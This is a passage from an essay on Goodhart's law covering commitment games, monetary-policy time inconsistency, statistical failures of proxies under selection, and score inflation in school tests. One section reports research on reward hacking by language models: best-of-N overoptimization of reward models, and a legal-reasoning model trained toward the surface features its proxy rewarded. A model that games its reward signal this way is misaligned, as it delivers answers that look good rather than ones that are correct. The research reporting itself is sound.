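She can do better still by committing to a mixture. If she sets the quiz with probability p, the student gets p on average by cramming and 1 − p by studying, so studying is at least as good as cramming when p is at most one half. If the student studies, the examiner gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p on average. An even coin toss gives her 3.5, provided that the student studies when the two options are equally good. To avoid relying on that, she can set the quiz 49% of the time and get 3.49. The student then averages about 0.5, compared with 1 under a plain promise of an essay, but still has no better reply than studying.

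Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The follower sees the leader's strategy and plays a best response to it. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in finite two-player games, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, where nobody moves first. The result extends to *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared random device privately suggests a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Ties between the follower's best responses can leave the leader with several possible payoffs, so the theorem compares ranges of payoffs.

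The leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response, so, setting ties aside, the leader does no worse than in that equilibrium. The leader can also commit to a different strategy if that would be better for it.

This doesn't contradict matching pennies, because the theorem applies to a leader who can commit to the fair toss. Moving first with the best mixture brings no gain in a zero-sum game, but it can bring a clear gain in games with some common interest, such as the quiz and the essay. "Do not reveal your move" is therefore close to the opposite of what game theory recommends. If a player can commit to any mixture, knows the other side's payoffs and faces someone who will respond sensibly, the player should generally commit to the right strategy and make sure the other side knows it. The player may still have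 to hide the outcome of the coin toss.

### Promises that are tempting to break

By the day of the exam, the student has finished studying, so the examiner can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking her promise of an essay and giving the quiz. A student who foresees this will ignore the promise and cram, which leaves the examiner with 2 again. Announcing an essay therefore doesn't help her if she can still change her mind, even if she was sincere.

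The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem throughout economic policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they argued that a plan can be the best available when a government makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. It arises when people's decisions now depend on what they expect the government to do later. For example, a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is cheaper than letting them flood. Builders know this, so they build there despite the announcement.

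A simple model of monetary policy shows the cost. Suppose a government likes the extra employment that comes from surprise inflation and dislikes inflation itself, so that its payoff is

b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is the value the government puts on each point of surprise. Once wages are fixed, another point of inflation brings a gain of b and a loss of about π, so the government raises inflation until π = b. People who understand its position expect exactly that. The surprise is zero, employment is no higher, and the government is left with −b²/2. If it had been bound to zero inflation, and people had believed it, its payoff would have been 0.

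The government in this model gains by visibly giving up its freedom to choose, which is the case for announced rules over year-by-year discretion. Secrecy wouldn't help it, because people can infer its move from its interests. Lucas warned that people's behaviour will change when policy does. Kydland and Prescott add that a policymaker who sensibly reconsiders the policy every year will end up with worse results than one who can't.

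The argument establishes that people should know the rule and trust it, which is a reason not to hide the measure as a cure for Goodhart's law, but it gives little help in choosing the measure. A government can commit itself to a bad proxy as firmly as to a good one. The British target for £M3 was public for years while £M3 was poorly connected with inflation. Commitment also makes a rule harder to drop when it turns out to be wrong.

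### What people can learn about a hidden rule

The comparison between leading and moving simultaneously assumes that the follower either sees the leader's strategy exactly or works it out by reasoning. In practice, people mostly look at what happened before. Students see past exam papers, and taxpayers hear who was audited.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a leader whose strategy the follower can only estimate from a limited number of past moves. They prove that if the game is not zero-sum and the leader's ideal commitment is a mixed strategy, in most cases the leader loses a substantial part of the payoff when the follower is even slightly uncertain about the mixture.

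The quiz and the essay show why. If the examiner chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the student does equally well by cramming or studying. Suppose the student sees only the last five papers and crams if most of them were quizzes, which happens half the time. The examiner averages 3.5 when the student studies and 1.5 when the student crams, so she averages 2.5 overall, less than the 3 she would get by always setting the essay.

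Muthukumar and Sahai's remedy is to move the commitment a little away from the line. If the examiner sets the quiz only 20% of the time, there is about a 6% chance that three or more of five papers will be quizzes, and her average payoff is about 3.08. With twenty-five past papers, she can set the quiz 30% of the time and get about 3.27. They show that this approach lets the leader get close to the ideal payoff as the number of observations grows. An examiner who sets one paper a year would need 25 years to build up that record, but she could avoid the wait by publishing the odds if she can make students believe them.

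In a zero-sum game, being poorly understood helps the leader. In one example, the leader chooses the first of two options with probability p, and the follower has three replies, which give the leader p, 1 − p or 3 − 4p. The leader's best commitment is p = ½, which gives the leader ½ if the follower knows p. The leader does better with the same p if the follower has seen only one earlier move and assumes the leader always makes it. If that move was the first option, the follower picks the third reply, expecting to hold the leader to −1, but the leader gets 1. If it was the second option, the follower picks the first reply and the leader gets ½. The leader's average rises to ¾.

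Secrecy therefore helps the leader when the leader gains from the other side's mistakes, as in matching pennies. In an exam, most of the student's mistakes leave the examiner worse off too. Muthukumar and Sahai also find that a leader can gain only a limited amount by misleading the follower about the strategy, and only because the follower responds wrongly to the leader's actual strategy.

With enough repetition, even those gains disappear. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a principal, such as an employer or a tax office, who deals with an agent over many rounds. The agent never sees the principal's strategy before acting, so it forecasts the strategy and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts need only be *calibrated*, which means roughly that, over all the rounds in which the agent makes a given forecast, the principal's strategy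 matches it on average. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

When agents make calibrated forecasts, the principal's long-run average payoff provably cannot exceed what the best announced commitment would have earned. In the quiz and essay game, that limit is 3.5. An examiner might set essays for several years until students expect them, then switch to the quiz and get a payoff of 4. But the students will come to expect the quiz, and she will have to set essays again to win back their trust.

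The theorem also shows that the principal can reach the same ceiling without announcing anything, and even without knowing the agent's payoffs at the start, by learning from how the agent responds. So a hidden rule need not do worse than a published one in the end. But it can't do better, and while the two sides are still learning, mistakes like those of the student with five past papers can cause large losses.

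Haghtalab and colleagues apply their result to *strategic classification*, the study of rules that sort people who can change how they appear to the rule. For example, a bank scores loan applicants, who may open or close accounts to raise their scores. The theorem implies that hiding the formula protects the bank only temporarily if applicants learn well enough from experience. How well they learn is an empirical question. One unexplained rejection gives an applicant too little to forecast from, but applicants also compare notes and pay advisers who have seen hundreds of cases.

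The bank's highest possible long-run average depends on the rules it can use. If every available formula predicts repayment poorly, the best announced commitment will also do poorly, and hiding it won't raise the average. These theorems compare ways of using a given set of options and take the payoff from each combination as known. The general reading of Goodhart's law goes beyond them because it is about what happens when nobody has an option that closely matches the goal.

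### Why organisations announce their measures

A commenter on *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, whose job largely consisted of choosing measures, objected to the proposal that only top management should know the measure, because such a company would neglect a powerful tool. In the commenter's experience, the correlation between a well-chosen measure and the goal holds at first after the announcement and weakens only over time. It holds at first because many of the things people do to improve the measure also improve the goal.

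This is one manager's account, with no figures, but it fits the exam with costs of 6. Employees with limited time may do much more about a clear target than about a vague goal. In this account, an announced measure also works only for a time. People first try the obvious ways of improving the number, which are mostly honest if the measure was well chosen, and find the dishonest ways later. A manager could then sensibly announce a measure, take the early gains and replace it before it stops working.

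The same commenter similarly recommended that managers pick several measures that normally go along with the goal. Managers could either announce them all together or use one for two quarters and then switch to another, without telling staff in advance what comes next. The commenter thought this would be effective but would make the manager very unpopular. Someone else asked why the next measure had to be secret, and proposed telling staff in advance that the company would use whichever of the measures was most critical at the beginning of the next quarter.

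Another practical difficulty with hiding the measure was that a company would need a new one each time an employee guessed the old one, and would soon run out. One reply was to keep a fixed list of measures, which could be public, and pick from it at random at each switch, or combine the measures with random weights. This replaces a secret rule with a public rule and a hidden random draw. Like students who know the syllabus, the staff will work on the whole list if the reward is large enough compared with the effort, and the company will benefit if the list as a whole comes close to what it wants.

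Fairness is another reason to publish. A secret is rarely secret from everyone, and in the exam with costs of 6, who passes then depends on who heard the leak. Students who think the draw is fair learn nothing and fail, while a student who has heard from a friend that the exam is on A learns A, passes and gains 4. In a company, the people who know the manager best will probably guess best what a hidden measure is, and the company may promote them for it. Publishing the measure gives everyone the same chance to aim at it, including those who will do so cynically.

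Organisations also announce measures so that people will believe in the rewards. The police chief paid by hours worked and complaints lodged because his officers could check both. A manager who decides bonuses by hidden criteria is tempted, like the examiner, to change the criteria once the work is done. An organisation may therefore deliberately choose a worse proxy, because a promise based on a better one would be hard to believe.

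Some institutions publish part of the rule. A commenter in the thread describes how Britain assessed university research at the time. Each department had to list its researchers' publications, grants and awards in detail. The assessors issued general guidelines but judged the material in private, relying on expert review and using indicators only where they thought them appropriate. The data they asked for changed from one round to the next. Government funding depended on the outcome, so every department that did research was desperate for a good rating. The commenter offers this as a way to avoid having a fixed proxy, but a department that has to list its grants can guess that grants count, and it will presumably try to win more of them. Because the judging is private, departments don't know how much each item is worth, which makes it harder for them to gain by trading one for another.

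Vague rules can also make people more cautious than a precise rule would. Another commenter had heard that Chinese censors give no specific guidelines and act against whatever they consider over the line, so writers avoid anything that might be close to it. A reply compares this to Section 28, a British law that banned the promotion of homosexuality in schools but didn't define promotion, so schools avoided mentioning the subject. Both accounts are second-hand, but people have good reason to stay well away from a boundary they can't locate if the penalty for crossing it is severe. That may suit a censor, but it would hurt an employer who wants staff to take sensible risks, because staff would avoid many of the things the employer wanted them to try.

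## Do measures fail when nobody is gaming them?

Every game so far has had a second player who could respond to the measure. If Goodhart's law is only advice about such players, a measure that nobody can respond to should stay as accurate as it was. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its statistical relationship with the goal, and only one of them needs a second player.

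| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | School example | Needs another player? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regressional** | Choosing high values of the proxy also chooses large errors | The top scorer in an exam was probably lucky as well as able | No |
| **Extremal** | At extreme values, the proxy relates to the goal differently than it does in ordinary cases | Pupils who do two hours of homework a night may learn more than those who do one, but those who do seven may be exhausted | No |
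| **Causal** | Whoever uses the proxy acts in a way that changes its connection to the goal | A teacher trains a class in general exam technique, and two tests that used to agree now agree less | No |
| **Adversarial** | Someone with different aims acts on the proxy | A teacher whom the department judges by results drills 5 × 5 and 7 × 8 | Yes |

Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on whose measure it is. If a teacher sets a test for her own information and then raises the marks, she spoils her own measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal failure. If the department set the test to judge her, the same act is adversarial. They also point out that an adversary often works through the other kinds of failure, for example by pushing a proxy into a range where it was already unreliable. In those cases the adversary widens a gap between proxy and goal that already existed.

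### Luck at the top of the list

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose an exam score S is the sum of ability A and luck E:

S = A + E

A and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The candidates don't know how the employer will judge them, so none of them can prepare for it. The expected ability of a candidate who scores s is then

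s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E)) = s/2

A candidate who scores 3 therefore has an expected ability of 1.5. The score could have come from an ability of 3 and no luck, but large values of either are rare, so 1.5 of each is more likely.

Across all candidates, the correlation between score and ability is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the employer keeps only the top tenth by score, the correlation within that group is about 0.38, and within the top hundredth it is about 0.30. Selecting the top tenth reduces the variance of scores from 2 to 0.34. Candidates with the same score still differ in ability as much as before, so differences in score are a weaker guide to who is better.

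In one sense the score is no longer a good measure, since it now does a poor job of ranking the people the employer is considering. But it is still useful for choosing them. Average ability is 0 among all candidates, 1.24 in the top tenth by score and 1.88 in the top hundredth, so the employer gains by being more selective. An employer who could see ability directly would do better, with an average of 1.76 in the top tenth.

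The employer may still feel cheated, because the top tenth averaged 2.48 on the exam but will average only 1.24 if they sit a second exam of the same kind, with fresh luck.

### Is this only regression to the mean?

A sceptic can reply that this is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and that people have wrongly treated it as a case of Goodhart's law. It happens even when nobody sets a target. Expected ability was half the score before the employer used the exam to hire, and it still is afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The correlation fell only because the employer hired from a small part of the range of scores, which lowers almost any correlation.

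*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, similarly plays down the regressional kind, which "seems like the easiest form of Goodhart to beat—just use Bayes!" In the exam, using Bayes means combining the score with what the employer already knows about the spread of ability and luck. Here that halves the score, so the employer correctly expects an average ability of 1.24 from the top tenth.

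Halving every score corrects the forecast but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the employer hires the same people and still misses more able candidates who had a bad day. The correction changes who is hired only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 on the ordinary test and another scores 2.4 on a longer test, where luck has a variance of only 0.25. The first has an expected ability of 1.5 and the second 2.4 × 1/1.25 = 1.92, so the employer should prefer the second candidate despite the lower score.

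The sceptic seems mostly right. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because no inexact measure can avoid it, but an unavoidable effect can still be mild. The exam is no worse a guide after the employer uses it than it was before. A defender of the game-theoretic reading can concede this case without losing much. The reading is harder to defend if selecting more strongly on a secret measure can make the outcome worse, or if a real relationship can disappear without anyone exploiting it.

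### When choosing harder makes things worse

Suppose 100,000 candidates sit an exam and their knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each score equals the candidate's knowledge, except that a clerical error adds a random number of marks, always more than 100, to one script in a thousand. The errors are unrelated to the candidates' knowledge.

If a university admits the top 10,000 candidates by score, their average knowledge is about 95. If it admits the top 3,000, the average rises to 97. The average then falls as the university becomes more selective, to 95 for the top 1,000, 75 for the top 200, and 50 for the top 100, which is what a lottery would achieve. The 100 candidates with clerical errors always top the list, but they barely affect the average of a large intake.

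Here too, someone who knew about the errors could use Bayes' rule and prefer candidates just below 100 to those far above it. But they would need to know what the errors look like at scores almost nobody gets, where there is the least evidence. In the exam with normally distributed luck, by contrast, the employer could learn the correction from candidates with ordinary scores.

The two exams differ in the *tails* of their distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so very large values are almost impossible. A power law has a heavy tail, so doubling a large value divides its probability by only a fixed factor. When a score is extremely high, the more likely cause is ability or error, whichever has the heavier tail.

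El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several combinations in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treating the proxy as the goal plus an independent error.

| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy falls very slowly towards zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
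| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected group |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The proxy becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation eventually turns negative |

The correlation is negative because weak candidates need larger errors than strong ones to reach the same cut-off, and power-law errors that pass a threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Among those admitted, weaker candidates therefore score higher on average. For example, if the probability density of an error of size x falls as 1/x⁴, a candidate with ability 0 who clears a cut-off of 10 will score 15 on average, and one with ability 1 will score 14.5.

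El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be from the cases with a bounded goal. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These alarming figures don't carry over to other distributions. In the exam with normal luck, the correlation was 0.71. The formula then gives 100%, meaning that the employer shouldn't select at all, but selecting the top hundredth worked very well. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example with a power-law goal and heavier-tailed errors, the harmful effect begins only at about the top one in four million. The effect of strict selection depends on the tails, so the correlation across all candidates is a poor guide to it.

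*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal among those selected approaches the average for everyone. With independent errors, selection can't do worse than choosing at random, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of clearing the cut-off.

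Choosing by a proxy can do worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a system can produce three outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each. One of these has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third output has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4, but it scores 0.64 because the proxy rewards a superficial feature it has. Across the outputs that the system normally produces, proxy and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. But picking the highest score gives the worst output, while an output drawn at random from the system would have an average quality of 0.74.

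El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case with no lower limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heaviest where the goal is worst, so stricter selection increasingly favours terrible outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between goal and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the score correlates positively with the goal before selection, stricter selection keeps raising the goal. In another example, the errors have a heavy tail and tend to be large where the goal is low, and stricter selection pushes the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter.

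These results show that a measure can fail badly with no opponent, but not how often this happens. An exam marked out of 100 limits the size of any error, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to estimate the tail of the errors when nobody can observe the goal. Errors on an ordinary school exam probably follow something closer to a normal distribution than a power law. Heavy tails seem more worrying when someone searches through a huge number of options and picks the single best.

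### A warning sign that stops warning

A relationship can also disappear because someone makes good use of it. Suppose a central bank knows that fast growth in credit tends to come before inflation. In a simple model, next year's inflation, measured from its target, is

π = X − R + U

where X is the warning sign, R is the effect of the bank's response, and U is everything the bank can't foresee. X and U are independent, with a variance of 1 each.

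If the bank does nothing, the correlation between the warning sign and inflation is about 0.71. If it offsets half of every warning (R = X/2), the correlation falls to 0.45. If it offsets every warning fully (R = X), inflation equals U and the correlation is zero. An economist who looked only at the data would conclude that credit growth is unrelated to inflation. If the bank believed this and stopped responding, the correlation would return.

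Nobody has exploited the bank, and the result would be the same if it kept secret that it watches credit. This case fits Goodhart's 1975 sentence about a regularity that collapses under "pressure for control purposes" more literally than most cases of gaming do. It also differs from the British experience with £M3, because this bank keeps inflation as close to its target as it can.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification this is a causal failure, and their nearest subtype is the one where the regulator acts on a link in the chain between goal and measure. A school can produce the same effect with a diagnostic test. If it tests pupils in September and tutors those with low scores until they catch up, the September scores will no longer predict June results. A new head teacher might then drop the test because it predicts nothing, and the old differences between pupils would return.

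The warning sign has stopped forecasting inflation, and secrecy would not have prevented that. A defender of the game-theoretic reading could object that this isn't a failure, since the bank got what it wanted. That is fair as far as the bank's goal goes, and the measure is still a good guide to what the bank should do. But it is now useless to an outsider who wants to predict inflation.

### Machines that search for high scores

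Exam candidates almost always know something about how they will be judged, so machine learning offers a cleaner test of whether measures fail without gaming. A *reward model* is a program trained on people's judgements to score a language model's answers. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers to a question and researchers keep the highest-scoring one. The measure is secret from the language model, which never receives the scores and writes the same kinds of answers whether N is 1 or 500.

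The standard early study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the goal, or "true" score. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those as proxies. As they used a proxy to pick the best answer from larger sets, the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They chose a formula for the true score using sets of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on sets of up to 60,000. They found the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning, which, unlike selection, changes the language model in response to the scores.

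Gao and colleagues pointed out that the kind of luck in the exam example could not explain this. With a normally distributed goal and independent normal errors, the true score must keep rising with the proxy. Either the errors followed some other distribution, or another of the four kinds of failure was involved.

In a more recent experiment, the goal was a correct answer, which can be measured directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to select one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. It also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

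One of their examples suggests what went wrong. The problem is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry two people do, when one of them does half as much as a third person, Sarah. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and divided into steps, but it used half of the wrong person's laundry instead of half of Sarah's. A short, correct answer to another question ranked 976th. The reward model had learned to favour answers that look thorough. The more answers the researchers collected, the more likely they were to find one that looked thorough but was wrong.

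The language model can't have been optimizing for the score, so selection alone accounts for the fall of almost eight points on GSM8K. The collapse on BigBench-Hard is weaker evidence about measures in general, because Yu and colleagues attribute it to problems much harder than those the reward model was trained on. They trained a second network on typical answers and used it to lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. Without hiding anything, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1% when selecting from 512 answers.

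Harder selection on a flawed measure can still improve results. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm whose control program proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A checking program predicted the result of each movement and chose one, and the researchers deliberately introduced errors into its predictions. Across all 60 tasks, the robot finished safely 43.8% of the time with one candidate movement and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate checker and 75 candidates, it finished safely 49.8% of the time, so the errors removed about half of the possible average gain.

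The results were worse in some groups of tasks, which the researchers picked because they showed the effect strongly. In one group involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted decisions where the chosen movement was unsafe although the checker had predicted it was safe. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, this count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

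The effect of selecting harder depends on the type of error, as in the theory. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting harder does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy harder must eventually reduce the true reward.

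Improving the proxy also has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a much larger reward model as the goal, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted their smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth is very slow either way. If their theory is right and the comparisons limit the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. They liken the process to choosing among normally distributed values using noisy comparisons, which is close to the employer's problem with the exam.

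### Does an optimiser count as a player?

A defender of the game-theoretic reading can still argue that these experiments are games, because game theory doesn't require a player to have intentions or even a mind. On this view, the researchers announced their move by giving the optimiser the proxy, and the optimiser played a best response by finding whatever scored highest.

This is reasonable when training changes the system being judged. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, training on a proxy raised the proxy reward from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The model's answers moved towards the surface features that the proxy rewarded. Like the follower in the leader–follower games, the model only maximised its own payoff, which here was the proxy reward.

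The game interpretation is much less convincing for best-of-N selection, because the language model that writes the answers doesn't respond to the score. Only the researcher acts on it, by using it to select an answer. If selection itself counts as the opponent, the researcher is playing against herself, and the advice not to reveal the measure becomes advice not to use it, which would keep the measure accurate but make it pointless.

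A hidden draw may still be useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if several measures have independent errors and the optimiser maximises its expected score, choosing one measure at random could have much the same effect as averaging them. But the benefit comes from cancelling errors, so an examiner who published the average would get it too. The benefit is also limited, because a plain average, they note, has a tail as heavy as that of its worst component.

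### What perfect secrecy would leave

How much of the gap between proxy and goal could secrecy remove? Suppose that some candidates in the employer's exam find out how they will be judged and drill for it:

S = A + E + D

D is the number of points a candidate gains from drilling, which adds nothing to ability. Like ability and luck, D is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and it is independent of both. The top tenth by score now have an average ability of 1.01. If the employer could keep the measure perfectly secret, D would vanish and the average would return to 1.24. A perfect measure of ability would give 1.76. Secrecy would therefore close about 31% of the gap between 1.01 and 1.76, and the other 69% is due to luck.

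These proportions depend on the invented variances. If the variance of drilling were raised to 4, secrecy would close about half the gap. The game-theoretic reading is a good approximation only where deliberate responses to the measure are large compared with its other errors. We can't use a theorem to determine whether this is true of a particular exam.

Luck is also the easiest of the remaining errors to reduce, because a longer exam averages it out. Neither secrecy nor length removes errors that are the same every time, such as those caused by a pupil's ease with exams or by a part of the subject that the exam never covers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of colleges that select applicants by their school grades. Pupils who take easier classes get higher grades, so the colleges may choose pupils who care more about grades than about learning, even if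 no pupil changes behaviour because of the policy. Secrecy also wouldn't make a warning sign predictive again if a central bank always acts on it, or stop an answer that merely looks right from getting the highest of 512 scores.

How much secrecy helps also depends on what the measure is used for. If drilling raised every candidate's score by the same number of points, their ranking wouldn't change and the employer would hire the same people. But an education department comparing this year's average with last year's would count the whole increase as learning.

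## What happened to school tests once stakes were attached?

When an education department attaches rewards or penalties to a test, scores often rise over the next few years. *Score inflation* is the part of that rise that exceeds any improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Researchers can't observe it directly, because no perfect record of what pupils know exists, so they look at scores on a second test of the same *domain*, the whole body of knowledge or skill that both tests sample. This *audit test* has no stakes, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

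Suppose scores on the rewarded test rise by 0.4 standard deviations over four years, while scores on the audit test rise by 0.1. (The standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are, so researchers can use it to compare tests with different scales.) The simplest estimate is that pupils improved by 0.1 and the other 0.3 is inflation.

That estimate can go wrong in several ways. If the rewarded test has more algebra and the audit test more geometry, a school that teaches algebra better will show a gap even though its pupils have learned something. Pupils may also not try hard on an audit test that doesn't count, but the trend in its scores is still sound if they try equally little every year. If stakes make pupils try harder on the rewarded test, however, its scores will rise with no change in what they know, and the earlier, lower scores will have understated their knowledge.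 Drilling and cheating can both produce a gap, so a gap alone doesn't identify the cause. And finding no gap proves little if the audit test is so similar to the rewarded one that the same tricks work on both.

### Seven ways to raise a score

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sorts teachers' responses to a test into seven kinds. The examples here are invented.

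| Response | Example | Are the gains real? |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching more** | The school adds an hour of math a week | Mostly |
| **Working harder** | Teachers mark homework they used to skim | Mostly |
| **Working more effectively** | A teacher finds a clearer way to explain fractions | Mostly |
| **Reallocation** | A teacher moves time from geometry, which the test rarely covers, to fractions | Depends on what pupils lose |
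| **Alignment** | A school rewrites its curriculum to match the test | Depends on what the school drops |
| **Coaching** | Pupils practise features of the questions that don't matter to the subject | Often not |
| **Cheating** | A teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets | No |

Reallocation can inflate scores even when everything on the test is worth learning. If pupils gain in fractions and lose as much in geometry, they know no more math overall, but their scores will rise on a test that is mostly fractions. Coaching can raise scores without teaching any of the subject. A pupil who can't solve 3x + 5 = 20 can still get the right answer on a multiple-choice test by putting each option in place of x. This works on equations the pupil has never seen, but not when pupils have to write their own answer.

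These responses require different amounts of knowledge of the test. A teacher who has pupils memorise answers must know the exact questions. Reallocation requires only a good idea of which topics will come up, and trying each option requires only knowing the format. Keeping the questions secret may therefore stop only the memorising.

### A district that changed its test

In the late 1980s J. J. Cannell reported that almost every American state claimed to be above the national average. Test publishers had calculated that average years earlier, so some of this may have been because pupils had improved since. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for more direct evidence in a large, poor urban district that had recently changed its test.

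Until 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to another, Test B. The district published each school's results, and people there considered the stakes high. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in *grade equivalents*, where 3.7 is the national average for a third-grader in the spring and each tenth is a month of schooling. The table shows the median school's math score.

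| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test C** | 4.25 (district's test) | – | 3.83 (audit) |
| **Test B** | – | 3.7 (first year) | 4.3 (district's test) |

Schools scored about 4.3 on whichever test they had been preparing for, and between 3.7 and 3.8 on one that was new to them or that they had stopped using. Part of the fall in 1987 came from Test B's more recent, harder national average. When Koretz and colleagues scored the 1990 audit against a similarly recent average, the median fell to 3.7, six months below Test B. The share of minority pupils in the typical school barely changed over these years, so it can't explain the fall on Test C.

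Schools also varied widely around the median. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B in 1990, and one scored more than three years lower.

The study's most useful results for the dispute about Goodhart's law are three comparisons between Test B and another test. The first used a *parallel form*, which has different questions built to the same plan as the original. The second used Test C. The third used an alternate test, written by the researchers, that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one correct answer. The numbers are national percentile ranks, with Test B first.

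| Second test | What changed | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parallel form of Test B** | The questions | 78 → 78 | 57 → 55 |
| **Test C** | The whole test, though still multiple choice | 67 → 51 | 42 → 38 |
| **Alternate test** | The format, with the same content | 61 → 46 | 42 → 35 |

Pupils did equally well in math on Test B and its parallel form, which suggests that teachers hadn't raised math scores by drilling the exact questions on Test B. Because pupils had no stake in the parallel form, this result also makes it hard to blame the other two gaps on a lack of effort.

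This comparison has weaknesses. Fewer than 140 pupils took the parallel form, and they happened to be stronger than the rest of the sample. They also took it a few weeks after the real test, so practice may have hidden a small loss. Still, the result suggests that fresh questions of the same kind would have changed this district's scores little. Its pupils had become good at Test B's type of question, including questions they had never seen.

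Predictable topics are also unlikely to explain the gap on the alternate test, because its topics matched those of Test B. Open-ended questions are harder, but the researchers allowed for this by giving both tests in two other districts, where Test B did not carry high stakes, to find out which scores on the two tests normally correspond.

The reading results are weaker. Schools did about four months worse on Test C in 1990 than in 1986, but reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so they had had little chance to become inflated. The gap between the two tests in 1990 ranged from nothing to about three months, depending on the calculation.

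*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that the evidence for score inflation depends heavily on one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The criticism is fair, since nobody can inspect Test B or repeat the study in the same place. But the incentives explain the secrecy. Koretz and colleagues promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised.

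### New questions every year

In Texas, pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluation and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. The state announced which test it would use and published the questions after each use. It also wrote new questions every year, which is close to the remedy for the education department that kept reusing the same two, 5 × 5 and 7 × 8. Scores rose so quickly in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

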